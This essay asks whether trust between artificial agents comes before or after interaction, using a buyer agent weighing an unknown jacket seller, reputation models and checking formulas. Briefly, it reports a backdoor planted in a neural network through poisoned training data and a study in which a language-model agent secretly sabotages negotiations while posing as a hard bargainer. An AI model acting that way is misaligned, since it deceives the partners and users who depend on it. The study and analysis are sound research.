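# Does trust between artificial agents come before interaction or result from it?

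## What the question asks

Philosophers of technology and computer scientists study trust between artificial agents, where programs or robots depend on one another's work without checking it. Some philosophers hold that one agent can come to trust another only through evidence of the other's past behavior. Others hold that agents could not interact at all without some trust from the start.

For example, a buyer agent, A, is looking for a used winter jacket for its owner. A seller agent, B, has listed one as "like new" for $40 and requires payment before shipping. A has never dealt with B and has no record of B's dealings with anyone else. A can pay, look elsewhere, or hold out for an inspection, which costs money and may mean losing the jacket to a quicker buyer.

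Programs already buy and sell in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes a marketplace set up in December 2025 for employees of the company's San Francisco office, in which its Claude language models did all the bargaining. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend, and the agents struck 186 deals, for goods that ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. The employees then exchanged the goods themselves, so a disappointed buyer could complain to a colleague, which A cannot do. *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand marketplace run by language-model agents, comes closer to A's choice because the buyer may inspect the item at a meetup before confirming the deal. *SoK* (2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, treats secure payment between "unknown and untrusted agents" as a problem not yet fully solved.

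### The terms

An artificial agent is a program or robot that acts on its own towards a goal and adapts to its surroundings. Mariarosaria Taddeo's *Modelling trust in artificial agents* (2010) adds that such agents have no mental states or feelings, and that an observer can know exactly how they decide because a designer wrote either the criteria or the rules for learning them. The second point fits a buying agent built on a language model less well, because its designers instruct it in ordinary language and nobody can work out a decision rule from those instructions.

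The trustor is the agent that depends on another, here A, and the trustee is the agent it depends on, here B. The roles depend on the task. If B shipped first and waited for payment, B would be the trustor.

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, with no further attitude towards it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of relying on a chair not to collapse. A relies on the payment network in this way. Most philosophers think trust involves something more, and they disagree about whether programs are capable of it.

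Trustworthiness is how far others can depend on an agent for a given task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust an attitude and trustworthiness a property. An agent can trust another that is not trustworthy, as when A pays B for a jacket and B sends one with a torn lining.

Some writers use "trustworthiness" for the track record itself. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026), which applies a theory of promises to people and machines, defines it as the history of earlier interactions with an agent, summarized in a single measure. Taddeo likewise computes it from past performance. This usage is risky here because a seller with no history then has no trustworthiness to respond to, so trust must come after interaction by definition. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated economy of trading agents, shows why it is useful to distinguish trustworthiness from the evidence for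 it. Two farms supply the market. One delivers reliably, while the other has lower costs but often ships late or incomplete orders. This difference exists before anyone has bought anything. Nobody tells the buying agents about it, though they can learn it by trading.

Monitoring is spending time or resources to check what a partner does, and it comes in degrees. In the promise-theory account, an agent that trusts completely does not check at all, while a suspicious one samples its partner's output often. Monitoring differs from preparing for the worst. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who trusts a friend to drive straight home but then secretly follows him the whole way, which seems to end the trust. A parent who buys extra insurance when lending a teenager the car, however, still trusts the teenager. Similarly, A could still be trusting B if it bought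 insurance against non-delivery, but probably not if it demanded a video of every seam.

### The two accounts

According to the testing account, which Taddeo has developed most fully for artificial agents, trust results from evidence about whether another agent is dependable. Agent A may deal with agent B before it has any such evidence, but it does not yet trust B.

According to the social account, trust is already part of social interaction, and any testing presupposes it. Agents that meet as buyer and seller are already in a relationship that includes trust, and they may assess each other within that relationship.

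### Gambetta's definition

Both sides use the sociologist Diego Gambetta's 1988 definition of trust as "a particular level of the subjective probability" that one agent assigns to another agent, or a group, taking a certain action. Marsh (2021), in *Pioneers*, quotes two further conditions from the definition. The trustor must assess the probability before it can monitor the action, or regardless of whether it ever could, and the action must affect what the trustor itself does.

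For A, the action is shipping a jacket that matches the listing. In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) quote a second formulation from Gambetta, in which calling someone trustworthy means that the probability of their performing the action is high enough for us to consider cooperating. How high it must be depends on the stakes. Suppose a good jacket is worth $55 to A's owner, a bad one is worth nothing, and an inspection costs $5. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that the jacket is good.

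- Paying unseen yields 55*p* − 40 dollars on average.
- Inspecting first, and buying only if the jacket is good, yields 15*p* − 5.
- Walking away yields nothing.

A does best to walk away when *p* is below one third, to inspect when *p* is between one third and 0.875, and to pay without inspecting when *p* is above 0.875. If inspections were free, A would never have a reason to pay without inspecting, however honest B was.

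The calculation does not specify where *p* comes from. It could summarise forty earlier sales or be a starting value that A's designer typed in. Gambetta's timing condition does not settle this either, since it places trust before the monitoring of one action, whether or not the two agents have interacted before. The definition is therefore compatible with both accounts of when trust arises, and each side criticises it for other reasons. Taddeo counts it among the analyses that consider only the trustor's beliefs and omit how trust affects the trustor's behaviour. Defenders of the social account object that it starts from a lone individual who calculates before cooperating.

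Castelfranchi and Falcone object for a different reason, which is that a single number leaves out too much. A might put *p* at 0.7 for two sellers, one who packs carelessly and one who occasionally cheats. Asking for better packaging makes sense only with the first. They also concede to the economist Oliver Williamson that if trust were only subjective probability, theorists could drop the word as redundant.

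### Three meanings of "precondition"

The claim that trust is a precondition of interaction can mean at least three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

On the temporal reading, A must trust B before they can exchange anything. This is the easiest version to refute, since a single first exchange without prior trust would refute it. Taddeo thinks such exchanges happen, and compares them to the meeting of Robinson Crusoe and Friday, who interact at first without trusting each other. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for commerce between agents on a blockchain, describes how to arrange one on purpose. An agent that hires another to run a computation deposits the payment in a smart contract, a program that holds the money. The hired agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract checks the proof and pays the agent. The agents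 don't need to trust each other, only the contract's code and the system that executes it. This is a counterexample to the claim that A must trust B first, but not to the weaker claim that A must trust something first. The method would also be hard to extend to the jacket, because no cryptographic proof shows that a lining is intact, so somebody would have to look and report.

On the evidential reading, an agent that tests a partner always uses some evidence or method that it is not testing at the same moment. In *BazaarBench*, the inspection returns the quality value stored with the listing, so a buyer that inspects depends on the platform to have stored the right value. The buyer could check the platform by some other means, but would then depend on those means. This seems correct, but it supports the social account less than it may appear to. A depends on the platform, not on B, and a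 defender of the testing account can call this reliance rather than trust. A could accept the platform's figure without trusting B at all.

On the constitutive reading, an interaction is social only if trust is part of it. Trust is then a precondition of social interaction without coming earlier in time, just as having three sides is a precondition of being a triangle. In the purchase, for example, A's message "I'll take it for $40" might be an offer only because both agents treat such messages as meant, which is already a form of trust. Examples of exchange without trust do little to refute this reading, because a defender can reply that those exchanges are not social and are more like using a vending machine. But unless the defender can explain what makes an interaction social without mentioning trust, the claim is true by definition and we learn nothing about A and B from it.

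The constitutive claim is also compatible with much of the testing account. A might need to treat B's messages as meant from the start, yet still need twenty good purchases before it stops inspecting B's goods.

### Time and structure

People often treat two further questions as one. The first is whether trust comes before interaction or after it. The second is whether trust is a relation between two agents or a property of some other relation between them.

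The purchase shows the structural difference. We can write P(A, B, g) for the relation in which A buys a good g from B. Buying is a first-order relation, meaning that it holds directly between agents, as informing and delegating do. If trust is also a first-order relation, it holds alongside the purchase, and we can write it as T(A, B). Taddeo instead writes T(P(A, B, g)). On her view trust is a second-order property, a feature of the buying itself. When the buying has this property, A spends less effort and does not supervise B.

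Her reason is that T(A, B) is too broad. If buying from someone on eBay meant trusting that person in general, it would also mean trusting them to be a good lawyer. This argument works against trust that isn't limited to a task, but it seems not to work against what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls three-place trust, in which A trusts B to do a particular thing, such as ship the jacket. Most philosophers treat that form as the basic one. It is limited to a task without being a property of another relation, so the structural question is still open.

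Either answer to it can go with either answer about time.

| | Before any dealings between A and B | After dealings between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| **Trust is a relation between agents** | The marketplace records a trust link from A to B when B registers, before B has sold anything. | After twenty good purchases, A trusts B. |
| **Trust is a property of the purchase** | A's designer has set it to skip inspections, so its first purchase from B goes through unchecked. | After twenty good purchases, A makes the next one without an inspection. |

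*AgentValve* (2026), a proposed payment system for open markets of AI agents, represents trust as links in a network and allows some trust before agents interact. A new seller can receive a first trust link before it has a record. A new buyer can make its first payment without its own trust link, because the payment runs through an intermediary called a TrustRoot, whose link to the seller must have enough capacity to cover the sum. Participants' feedback later updates the links, so the source of trust changes but its structure stays the same.

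Second-order trust is a property of an interaction, so it cannot exist without one, but it does not require an earlier interaction. For example, A's first purchase can be unsupervised.

Taddeo makes the same point with an example of two people who each trust a bank to pay their bills. One has read reviews, had a good impression of an employee, and seen all her bills paid so far. The other, whom Taddeo calls gullible, picked a bank indiscriminately and checked nothing, because he would rather run a high risk than think about it. She writes that in both relations the customer delegates to the bank and does not supervise it. Only the first customer's trust results from evidence. A buyer agent set never to inspect anything is like the second customer.

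So in Taddeo's definition, the claim that trust is an outcome rests on a separate condition, that the trustor selects the trustee rationally and on the basis of its trustworthiness. It does not follow from the claim that trust is second-order. When she widens the definition to cover human beings, she relaxes this condition and requires only that the trustor consider the trustee trustworthy. Even then, the gullible customer does not fit well, since a man who declines to think about whether his bank is trustworthy hardly considers it trustworthy. For artificial agents the rationality condition still applies, and any explanation of why A should not simply pay B without assessing its trustworthiness has to rest on that condition.

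## Taddeo's account of trust as a result of past performance

Taddeo studies programs because they make trust easier to analyse. People trust one another for economic, emotional and psychological reasons, and the weight of each reason changes with the circumstances. But a designer can build a program that chooses on a single known criterion. Taddeo assumes that the programs are fully rational, by which she means that they meet three conditions from rational choice theory. A program can compare any two options. If it prefers one option to a second and the second to a third, it prefers the first to the third. It always takes the option it prefers most.

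### The ratio and the threshold

Before A trusts B with a task, A calculates B's trustworthiness by dividing B's successes at that kind of task by B's attempts. If B has sold 20 used jackets and 18 matched their descriptions, its trustworthiness is 18/20, or 0.90. A then compares this figure with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.80, A trusts B to describe the next jacket correctly, but it would not trust a seller who described 15 of 20 jackets correctly and so scored 0.75.

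The score covers only one kind of task. Taddeo gives the example of an agent that reliably collects data on a user's recent purchases but may protect the user's privacy poorly. Likewise, B's score of 0.90 for jackets gives A no reason to think B will keep the owner's address private.

The designer can fix the threshold, or the agents can derive it from the average performance in the system. Either way, it has a minimum, because depending on B must be better for A than doing the job alone. Suppose A can ignore what sellers write and pick jackets from the photographs, and 75% of its picks turn out to be good. A gains nothing by depending on a seller who is also right 75% of the time, so the threshold must be above 0.75.

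Taddeo also sets the threshold above the agents' average performance, which is harder to justify. If five sellers score 0.90, 0.85, 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65, the average is 0.77, and only the best two pass a threshold of 0.80. But if all five improve to 0.95, the threshold must rise above 0.95, and A can no longer trust any of them, even though each is far better than A at judging photographs and a rational agent would have no reason to reject them.

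Neither requirement accounts for the cost of inspection. For the $40 jacket with a $5 inspection, the right threshold is 0.875, because A gains more by paying unseen than by inspecting first only when the probability of a good jacket is above that. A seller who scores 0.85 would pass a threshold of 0.80, but A would gain $6.75 on average by paying that seller unseen and $7.75 by inspecting first. The right threshold would be higher for a more expensive jacket or a cheaper inspection.

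The ratio also does not account for the length of the record. A seller whose only sale was good scores 1.00 and outranks B. Statistical versions of the ratio correct this defect.

### Crusoe and Friday

A seller who has sold nothing has a ratio of zero divided by zero, which is undefined rather than bad. Taddeo concludes that trust "does not occur a priori", and that in a system of purely rational agents nobody trusts an agent whose trustworthiness nobody has measured.

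The agents can still deal with each other, as Crusoe and Friday do in Taddeo's comparison, and trust follows only if the results are good. In Defoe's novel, Crusoe at first makes Friday sleep outside his inner wall, bars the door at night, and takes in the ladders and all the weapons. He later writes that he needed none of these precautions. Similarly, A can pay for an inspection each time it deals with an unknown seller, and stop inspecting once the seller's record is good enough.

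It is less clear that A would be irrational to trust an unknown seller. Suppose that 95% of the jackets sold on this marketplace match their descriptions, and that B has just joined. A knows nothing about B in particular, but 0.95 is a sensible estimate for a new seller and well above 0.875. If A pays without inspecting, it violates none of the three conditions, since it compares its options consistently and takes the best one. Taddeo would still say that A does not trust B, because she defines trustworthiness by the candidate's own performance. So the claim that trust cannot come first follows from this definition, not from the conditions on rational choice. On a broader testing account, the marketplace's general record could count as evidence about B, and A could trust B immediately.

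### Records from other agents

Taddeo considers an objection to her account. If trust depends on past interactions, it seems A could never trust a seller it will meet only once, and such encounters are common among programs.

Taddeo replies that B may have built its record with buyers other than A, or by working alone, and that any agent in the system can consult it. She compares the record to the founding year under a shop's name, as in "Smith & Son 1878", from which a stranger can infer that the firm has satisfied customers for a long time. Her working example is Web of Trust, a service that combined users' ratings of websites and showed the result to anyone deciding whether to trust a site.

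This answers the objection but narrows the account. A can trust B only after B has performed in some way, but A need not have dealt with B before. A could even trust B before B has dealt with any other agent, if B earned its score on a set of test tasks. So on Taddeo's account, trust results from past performance, whether or not that performance involved interaction.

Sharing inspection results also reduces each buyer's cost. If A had to inspect 20 of B's jackets itself, it would spend $100 before its first unsupervised purchase. A buyer that wants one jacket would never do this, but 20 buyers can produce the same record for $5 each if each publishes the result of one inspection.

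A shared record is useful only if it stays attached to the same seller. If B can open a new account after every bad sale, its record will always look clean. Turilli, Vaccaro and Taddeo argue in *The case of on-line trust* that a lasting online name is enough, even if nobody knows who is behind it. They imagine a rice seller and a customer at the end of the eighteenth century who know each other only by letter. After years of good dealings, the seller ships before receiving payment and the customer pays without checking the rice.

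Even when an agent's name is stable and its record is accurate, its past performance may not predict how it will treat a new partner. Falcone and Castelfranchi, in *Transitivity in Trust*, distinguish an agent's ability to do a task from its willingness. Ability is fairly stable from one partner to the next. Willingness may depend on friendship, gratitude or rank, and so may not carry over to a stranger. They think it does carry over when the motive is general, as when a seller wants money. Even then, B's score of 0.90 doesn't reflect who its buyers were. Its 18 good sales might all have gone to a large reseller whose business it wanted to keep, whereas A wants one jacket and has less to offer.

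*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a proposal for how AI agents should hand tasks to one another, offers a partial remedy. It replaces the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each issued by another agent for a particular context. A could see from this portfolio who B's satisfied customers were. But A would still depend on the agents that issued the credentials, which could lead to a regress.

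### Delegation without supervision

When A selects B for its trustworthiness, the purchase has the property Taddeo writes as T(P(A, B, g)). This saves A the effort of doing the task itself and of supervising B. If A trusts B's description of the jacket, it doesn't study the photographs or pay for an inspection.

Taddeo proposes to measure the level of trust by the effort that remains. Let *x* be the share of its resources that A spends, so that *x* is 0 if A leaves everything to B and 1 if A spends all it has on supervising or replacing B. The level of trust is

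*y* = (1 − 2*x*)³

which runs from 1 for complete trust to −1 for complete distrust. She allows other odd powers in place of the cube, and the table shows what difference they make.

| Share of resources spent, *x* | Power 1 | Power 3 (Taddeo's formula) | Power 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | −0.125 | −0.031 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

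Every column gives trust when *x* is below 0.5, neutrality at 0.5 and distrust above it. Taddeo could therefore divide relations into the same three groups with a straight line instead of a cube. The power has to be odd because squaring would turn complete distrust into complete trust.

Taddeo uses a power because other factors affect trust, such as the context, the trustor's needs and the urgency of the task. A higher power stands for a friendlier context. In a friendly marketplace agents need little supervision, so an agent that still spends a quarter of its resources on checking must trust its partner less than the same spending would suggest elsewhere. The table shows this lower trust, with a value of 0.031 for the fifth power and 0.125 for the cube. For distrust, however, the formula gives the wrong result. An agent that spends three quarters of its resources on checking ought to count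 as more distrustful in a friendly marketplace than in a dangerous one, but the fifth power moves it closer to neutral, from −0.125 to −0.031. Taddeo also offers no way to measure friendliness and so to choose between the third power and the fifth. The cube seems to be a choice of curve, and the exact values of *y* carry little information beyond their order.

A more serious problem is that the formula measures effort but doesn't account for evidence. Crusoe would have scored 1 on the first night if he had fallen asleep with the door open. A buyer agent that never inspects anything also scores 1 with every seller, but by Taddeo's definition it trusts none of them because it did not select them for their trustworthiness. The formula can therefore measure the level of trust only when Taddeo's definition is already met.

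It also fits poorly with the threshold. If sellers who score 0.90 and 0.99 both pass, A has no need to supervise either, so *x* is near 0 and *y* near 1 in both cases. A relation with *y* = 0.125 needs partial supervision, and a rule that sorts sellers into trusted and untrusted doesn't determine when to supervise partially. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by contrast, agents with low trust face spending caps and mandatory oversight, and oversight shrinks as their reputation grows.

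### Trusting B for everything

Taddeo objects to the simpler notation T(A, B) because A would then have to trust B with any task, even legal work. This doesn't follow, even if trust is a two-place relation. "A employs B" also relates two agents without mentioning a task, and it doesn't mean that A employs B for every job. Faulkner (2015), in *The Attitude of Trust is Basic*, argues that "X trusts Y" implies that there is something X trusts Y to do, but that there is always a limit to what we will trust anyone with. He also argues that this general attitude is more basic than trust in someone to do a particular thing, partly because infants trust their parents before they can think about particular tasks. Taddeo can set this second claim aside, since her agents have no attitudes, but she still needs to answer the first.

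Three-place trust, T(A, B, g) or "A trusts B to supply g", avoids the objection and is still first-order. The computer scientists' models that Taddeo criticises are not obviously open to her argument either. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat trust as a relation between a trustor, a trustee, a context, a task and the trustor's goal, and they explicitly set aside the two-place "X trusts Y".

Adding places to the relation can also capture finer limits on trust. Kearns (2022), in *Contextual Trust*, describes lending his car to a friend who had recently got his American licence. The friend drove well in the suburbs but then went the wrong way down a one-way street in San Francisco. Kearns still trusts him to drive the car, but only in the suburbs, so he adds context as a fourth place. For A, the context might be the weeks before Christmas, when B packs in a hurry.

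Taddeo anticipates only part of this. She considers the claim that A trusts B generally to be an honest seller, and replies that this trust ranges over all the sales in which B acts honestly, which she takes to support her definition. But her reply shows only that her notation can describe the case. The three-place notation can describe it too, because we can say that T(A, B, g) holds whenever A's purchase of g from B has Taddeo's property.

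The two notations give different answers when there is no purchase. Suppose A's owner already has a winter jacket. After 20 good purchases, A may still hold a high estimate of B and be ready to buy from it unchecked. On the three-place view, A trusts B now. On Taddeo's view, A has assessed B as trustworthy but does not trust it, because trust is a property of a purchase and A is not making one. Ordinary usage favours the three-place view here, since people say they trust a plumber even when their pipes are fine. But Taddeo's view has the advantage of explaining what trust changes. It treats trust as a way of buying, so A buys without supervision just as it might buy quickly or in bulk. A three-place theorist would have to add this effect as a separate claim.

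Taddeo's objection to T(A, B) therefore doesn't show that trust is second-order. The case for Taddeo's view depends on whether we use "trust" to mean A's readiness to leave B unsupervised or the unsupervised dealing itself.

### Human trustors

To cover people, Taddeo makes her definition more abstract. She compares the change to looking at a map first with the naked eye and then with a magnifying glass. The general definition no longer requires the trustor to select the trustee rationally, and it widens the benefit from saved effort to the property of "being advantageous for the trustor". Each particular case specifies how the trustor judges the trustee and what the trustor gains.

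The wider benefit causes a problem with betrayal. If A's owner trusts a seller who takes the money and sends nothing, the purchase was not advantageous, so the definition, read literally, implies that the owner never trusted the seller. Turilli and colleagues partly avoid this by saying elsewhere in their paper that trust implies the prospect of an advantage, which a swindled buyer had.

They also allow people to judge trustworthiness by feelings, social habits or religious beliefs, alongside performance or instead of it. Someone who trusts a seller because they attend the same church therefore fits the definition, even if the seller has never sold anything. So in Taddeo's account, people's trust still follows a judgement about the trustee, but only trust between the idealised programs has to result from past performance. In a chapter of *The Routledge Handbook of Trust and Philosophy*, Ess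 notes that Taddeo herself recognises rational trust among machines as a limited sense of trust.

Turilli and colleagues also reject the view that trust needs a shared background of norms. They cite a survey by Yamagishi and Kikuchi that found more trust among Americans than among Japanese. They accept the explanation that Japanese society punishes unfair behaviour more reliably, so people there can rely on penalties and have less need to judge one another, while Americans have fewer guarantees and learn to tell whom to trust. This is some evidence that stronger enforcement doesn't bring more trust. But both societies have many shared norms, so the comparison cannot show that trust would arise without any.

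### Trust as a help to later dealings

Although Taddeo treats trust as a result of past performance, she says that it promotes social interaction. She begins her paper by agreeing with the sociologist Niklas Luhmann that people without any trust could not even get out of bed. She ends it with Hobbes, saying that the benefits of mutual trust are the reason to leave the war of all against all and form a society. Mark Coeckelbergh objects to this picture of separate individuals who come together later.

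The two claims are compatible if they concern different times. Early dealings take place under supervision and produce a record. A good record makes supervision unnecessary, so later dealings take less effort and there are more of them. Turilli and colleagues add that trustworthy agents then take part in more and more dealings, while untrustworthy ones gradually lose their partners. A newcomer may lose out too, since buyers who can choose a seller with a good record have little reason to inspect a seller without one.

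The process also has a weakness that follows from the definition, which is that A stops collecting evidence when it stops inspecting. This matters little for jackets, because the owner will notice a torn lining. But the problem is more serious if B has been selling customers' addresses, because A's record of B will stay perfect.

Taddeo comes close to this point in *Trusting Digital Technologies Correctly*. This later essay keeps the definition of trust as a property of relations and illustrates it with Alice, who tells Bob that the grocery store is closed. Bob trusts her, so he doesn't walk over to check or ask how she knows. But Taddeo stresses that a system can have too much trust as well as too little, because unlimited trust removes all control and coordination. She warns against a habit of "trust and forget", in which people notice a technology only when something goes badly wrong.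 Her example is COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Its users had trusted it, and its errors came to light because the news organisation ProPublica examined its predictions. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated 45% of black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants.

Even a complete and honest record is sometimes not enough. *Trusting artificial intelligence in cybersecurity is a double-edged sword* (Taddeo, McCutcheon and Floridi, 2019) considers AI systems that defend computer networks. An attacker can plant a backdoor in such a system, a hidden association that leaves it working normally until a particular input triggers the backdoor. In one experiment, researchers added pictures of stop signs with a special sticker to a neural network's training data and labelled them as speed limit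 signs. The network then misread any stop sign that carried the sticker, which no one could have predicted from its record on ordinary signs.

Taddeo and her co-authors conclude that past behaviour does not predict how such systems will respond to future attacks, and that trust in them is therefore unwarranted. They still recommend using the systems, but under constant monitoring, with each one compared to a clone running in controlled conditions. They call this reliance, meaning delegation with control. In 2010 Taddeo had described high trustworthiness as a guarantee of future good behaviour. She and her co-authors still hold that trust requires an assessment of trustworthiness, but no longer assume that a good record always supplies one. For A, this means B's 18 good sales out of 20 are evidence about the next jacket only if the same program is still running the shop and nobody has tampered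 with it.

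## How agents test whether a partner can be depended on

B's record is useful to A only as a guide to what B will do next. In *The Sociology of Secrecy* (1906), Georg Simmel, one of the founders of sociology, describes confidence in another person as a "hypothesis of future conduct" that is certain enough to act on. He places confidence between knowledge and ignorance, because someone who knew everything about a partner would not need to trust him and someone who knew nothing could not.

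How much a trustor has to know about a partner depends on the kind of transaction. In Simmel's example, a merchant selling grain needs to know only whether the buyer can pay. To take someone on as a business partner, he also has to know their moral standards and temperament. A's purchase of one jacket resembles the grain sale. Customs, institutions and public opinion reduce what strangers have to know about each other, because they make people's conduct predictable whatever each person is like.

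Simmel adds in a footnote that people also have a kind of faith in one another that comes from neither experience nor hypotheses. He suspects that some of it remains even in calculated dealings. Those who explain trust through testing leave this faith out and try to show that the hypothesis is enough. Computer scientists have worked out in some detail how an agent could form and revise such a hypothesis.

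### Counting successes and failures

Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a method that several later systems adopted. It assumes that B has some fixed probability of success, which A doesn't know. A represents what it knows with a beta distribution, a curve over all the values from 0 to 1 that this probability could have. The curve has two parameters, and both start at 1, which makes it flat, so that every value is equally likely before A has any evidence. Each success then adds one to the first parameter, and each failure adds one to the second. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the mean of the curve is

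(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

and A uses this as its estimate that the next deal will succeed. Eight successes and two failures give Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 9/12, or 0.75.

| Record | Taddeo's ratio | Beta mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sales | undefined | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1 good | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 18 good, 2 bad | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
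| 80 good, 20 bad | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.04 |

Under the beta model, a seller with a single good sale no longer outranks B, who has 18 good sales out of 20. B's score drops from 0.90 to 0.86, just below A's threshold of 0.875 for paying without inspection, so A should keep inspecting B's jackets for a while. A seller with no failures passes 0.875 after seven sales.

Unlike a bare ratio, the model also gives a standard deviation, shown in the last column. It measures how widely the plausible values spread around the mean, and it shrinks as evidence accumulates. A ratio of 0.80 can come from ten sales or a hundred, but the standard deviation is three times as large after ten.

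The spread makes no difference for a single purchase, because A's average gain depends only on the mean. It matters when A can collect more evidence before deciding, or will deal with B again. *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper* (Kerr and Cohen, 2009) describes a later model, TRAVOS, that uses the spread this way. The agent makes an estimate from its own dealings and calculates how likely the true value is to lie within an acceptable distance of that estimate. If the probability is too low, the agent asks other buyers. Castelfranchi and Falcone's general rule is to stop collecting evidence when another piece would cost more than the improvement in the decision is worth.

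Reports from other buyers enter the beta model as extra counts, and Jøsang and Ismail reduce the weight of each report according to the reporter's own record. Ten good reports count as about three if the buyer who sent them has five good ratings and no bad ones, and as zero if that buyer has no ratings. This keeps B from benefiting from invented reviewers, but A must already believe some reporters before any report can count.

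### From an estimate to a rate of checking

In *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, Mark Burgess offers a formula for partial supervision, which Taddeo's threshold doesn't cover. Past conduct sets an estimate of the partner, and the estimate sets the rate of checking:

*v* = √(2(*V*_R − *V*_S − risk) / *ρ*)

The letters S and R stand for the sender and receiver of a promise, here B and A.

- *V*_S is A's assessment of how well B will keep its promise. Burgess notes that simple systems often have to start from a 50–50 guess.
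- *V*_R is A's assessment of its own effort in accepting what B promises, which serves as the standard for *V*_S.
- Risk is the part of the gap between the two that A accepts without checking.
- *ρ* is a weight for A's involvement. The larger it is, the less checking a given gap produces.
- *v* is the rate at which A checks.

Burgess does not specify the units, so this example assumes that *v* counts inspections per purchase, *V*_R is 1 and *ρ* is 0.5. B has eight good sales and two bad ones, so *V*_S is 0.75. If A accepts no risk, *v* is √(2 × 0.25 / 0.5), or 1, and A inspects every jacket. If A accepts a risk of 0.16, *v* is √(2 × 0.09 / 0.5), or 0.6, and A inspects three out of every five jackets. If A accepts the whole gap of 0.25 between *V*_R and *V*_S, it inspects none.

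Because of the square root, *v* falls only to 0.2 when A accepts no risk and *V*_S rises to 0.99, so A still inspects one jacket in five and keeps collecting evidence. But if A accepts a risk of 0.16, it stops inspecting as soon as *V*_S reaches 0.84 and may miss later changes in B's conduct.

Burgess gets the formula from an analogy with kinetic energy, in which the effort of checking rises with the square of its rate. He doesn't derive it from the price of an inspection and the loss on a bad jacket, which can give a different answer. With *p* at 0.75, A gains $6.25 on average by inspecting and $1.25 by paying without inspecting, so for one jacket it should inspect. Checking three in five would make sense if frequent inspections became more expensive, or if occasional ones were enough to keep B honest. The formula is therefore better evidence for the direction of the relationship than for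 its exact shape. Burgess also points out that agents differ in how much checking they can do, since a battery-powered vehicle has less energy to spare than a program in a data centre.

An agent may also have an accurate estimate of a partner's dependability and fail to use it. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents negotiate 20 deals in a row, each needing four of the five votes. One agent secretly tried to prevent a deal and disguised its obstruction as hard bargaining. After each negotiation, the honest agents counted the others' good and bad acts, and a program turned the counts into beta estimates.

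In the main setting, honest agents ranked the saboteur below all their other partners in roughly 90–95% of assessments. But its score stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to the starting score of 0.5, while honest agents' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80. Agents could therefore identify the saboteur by comparing it with other partners, but its score alone would hardly have distinguished it from an agent they had never worked with.

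These estimates did little good by themselves. In a second setting, agents running on Grok 4.1 Fast reached a deal in 45.5% of negotiations without scores and in 35.5% with them. When their instructions also explained how to use the scores in proposals and votes, they reached a deal in 68.5%. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash gained almost nothing from the same explanation. Designers therefore need to pay as much attention to Burgess's second step, from estimate to behavior, as to the first.

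### Why B might fail

Castelfranchi and Falcone's objection to a single number applies to the beta estimate too. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is going out with a boy from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the boy's character and upbringing, not for the probability that the boy will assault her, and he has no interest in the colour of the boy's car. A theory of trust should explain why some of these facts matter and others don't, which a bare probability can't do.

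In their account, A must believe that B is able to do the task and that B will actually do it. If B has intentions, the second belief requires A to believe that B has decided to do the task and won't change its mind. A must also believe that depending on B is better than not doing so. A's degree of trust is the product of its certainty about each of B's opportunity, ability, intention and persistence. If A puts these at 1, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.9, its trust is about 0.77. If a postal strike then halves B's opportunity to deliver, A's trust falls to about 0.38, even though its estimates of B's ability, intention and persistence have not changed.

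A could not tell from a record of late parcels whether the cause was a strike or B's loss of interest in small orders, and the right response depends on the cause. During a strike, A should look for another carrier. If B has lost interest, A should offer it a reason to care about small orders. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that two agents facing the same overall probability of success may reasonably decide differently, because some agents are more willing to risk bad luck than to risk a bad partner.

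This is a good objection to using the record alone, but not to using probability. If the four factors are independent, as Castelfranchi and Falcone assume, and A's certainties are probabilities, then multiplying those certainties gives the probability that B delivers. A defender of the beta model could count failures of ability and failures of willingness separately.

When A finds a torn lining, it can't tell whether B overlooked the tear or hid it. The pattern of mistakes over many sales may help, since a careless seller should sometimes make mistakes that favour the buyer, while a cheat's "mistakes" will nearly all favour the seller. Two failures out of 20 are too few for A to tell.

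### Good records as preparation for fraud

A willing and able seller may be honest only as long as honesty is profitable. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by rating each other. The buyer grew suspicious just before paying.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010) proved in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents* that a seller can exploit the beta model this way indefinitely. Suppose buyers trust any seller whose estimate is at least *T*. A seller that has just reached *T* and then cheats once needs *T*/(1 − *T*) honest deals to return to it, which is four deals when *T* is 0.8 and nine when it is 0.9. The seller can repeat this cycle without knowing the settings of the buyer's trust model.

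When every deal has the same value, this result is less harmful than it sounds. At A's threshold of 0.875, the seller must deliver seven good jackets for every bad one. A gains $15 on each good jacket and loses $40 on the bad one, so it ends up $65 ahead, the same as if it had inspected all eight. A threshold based on the price and the cost of inspection already allows for one bad jacket in eight.

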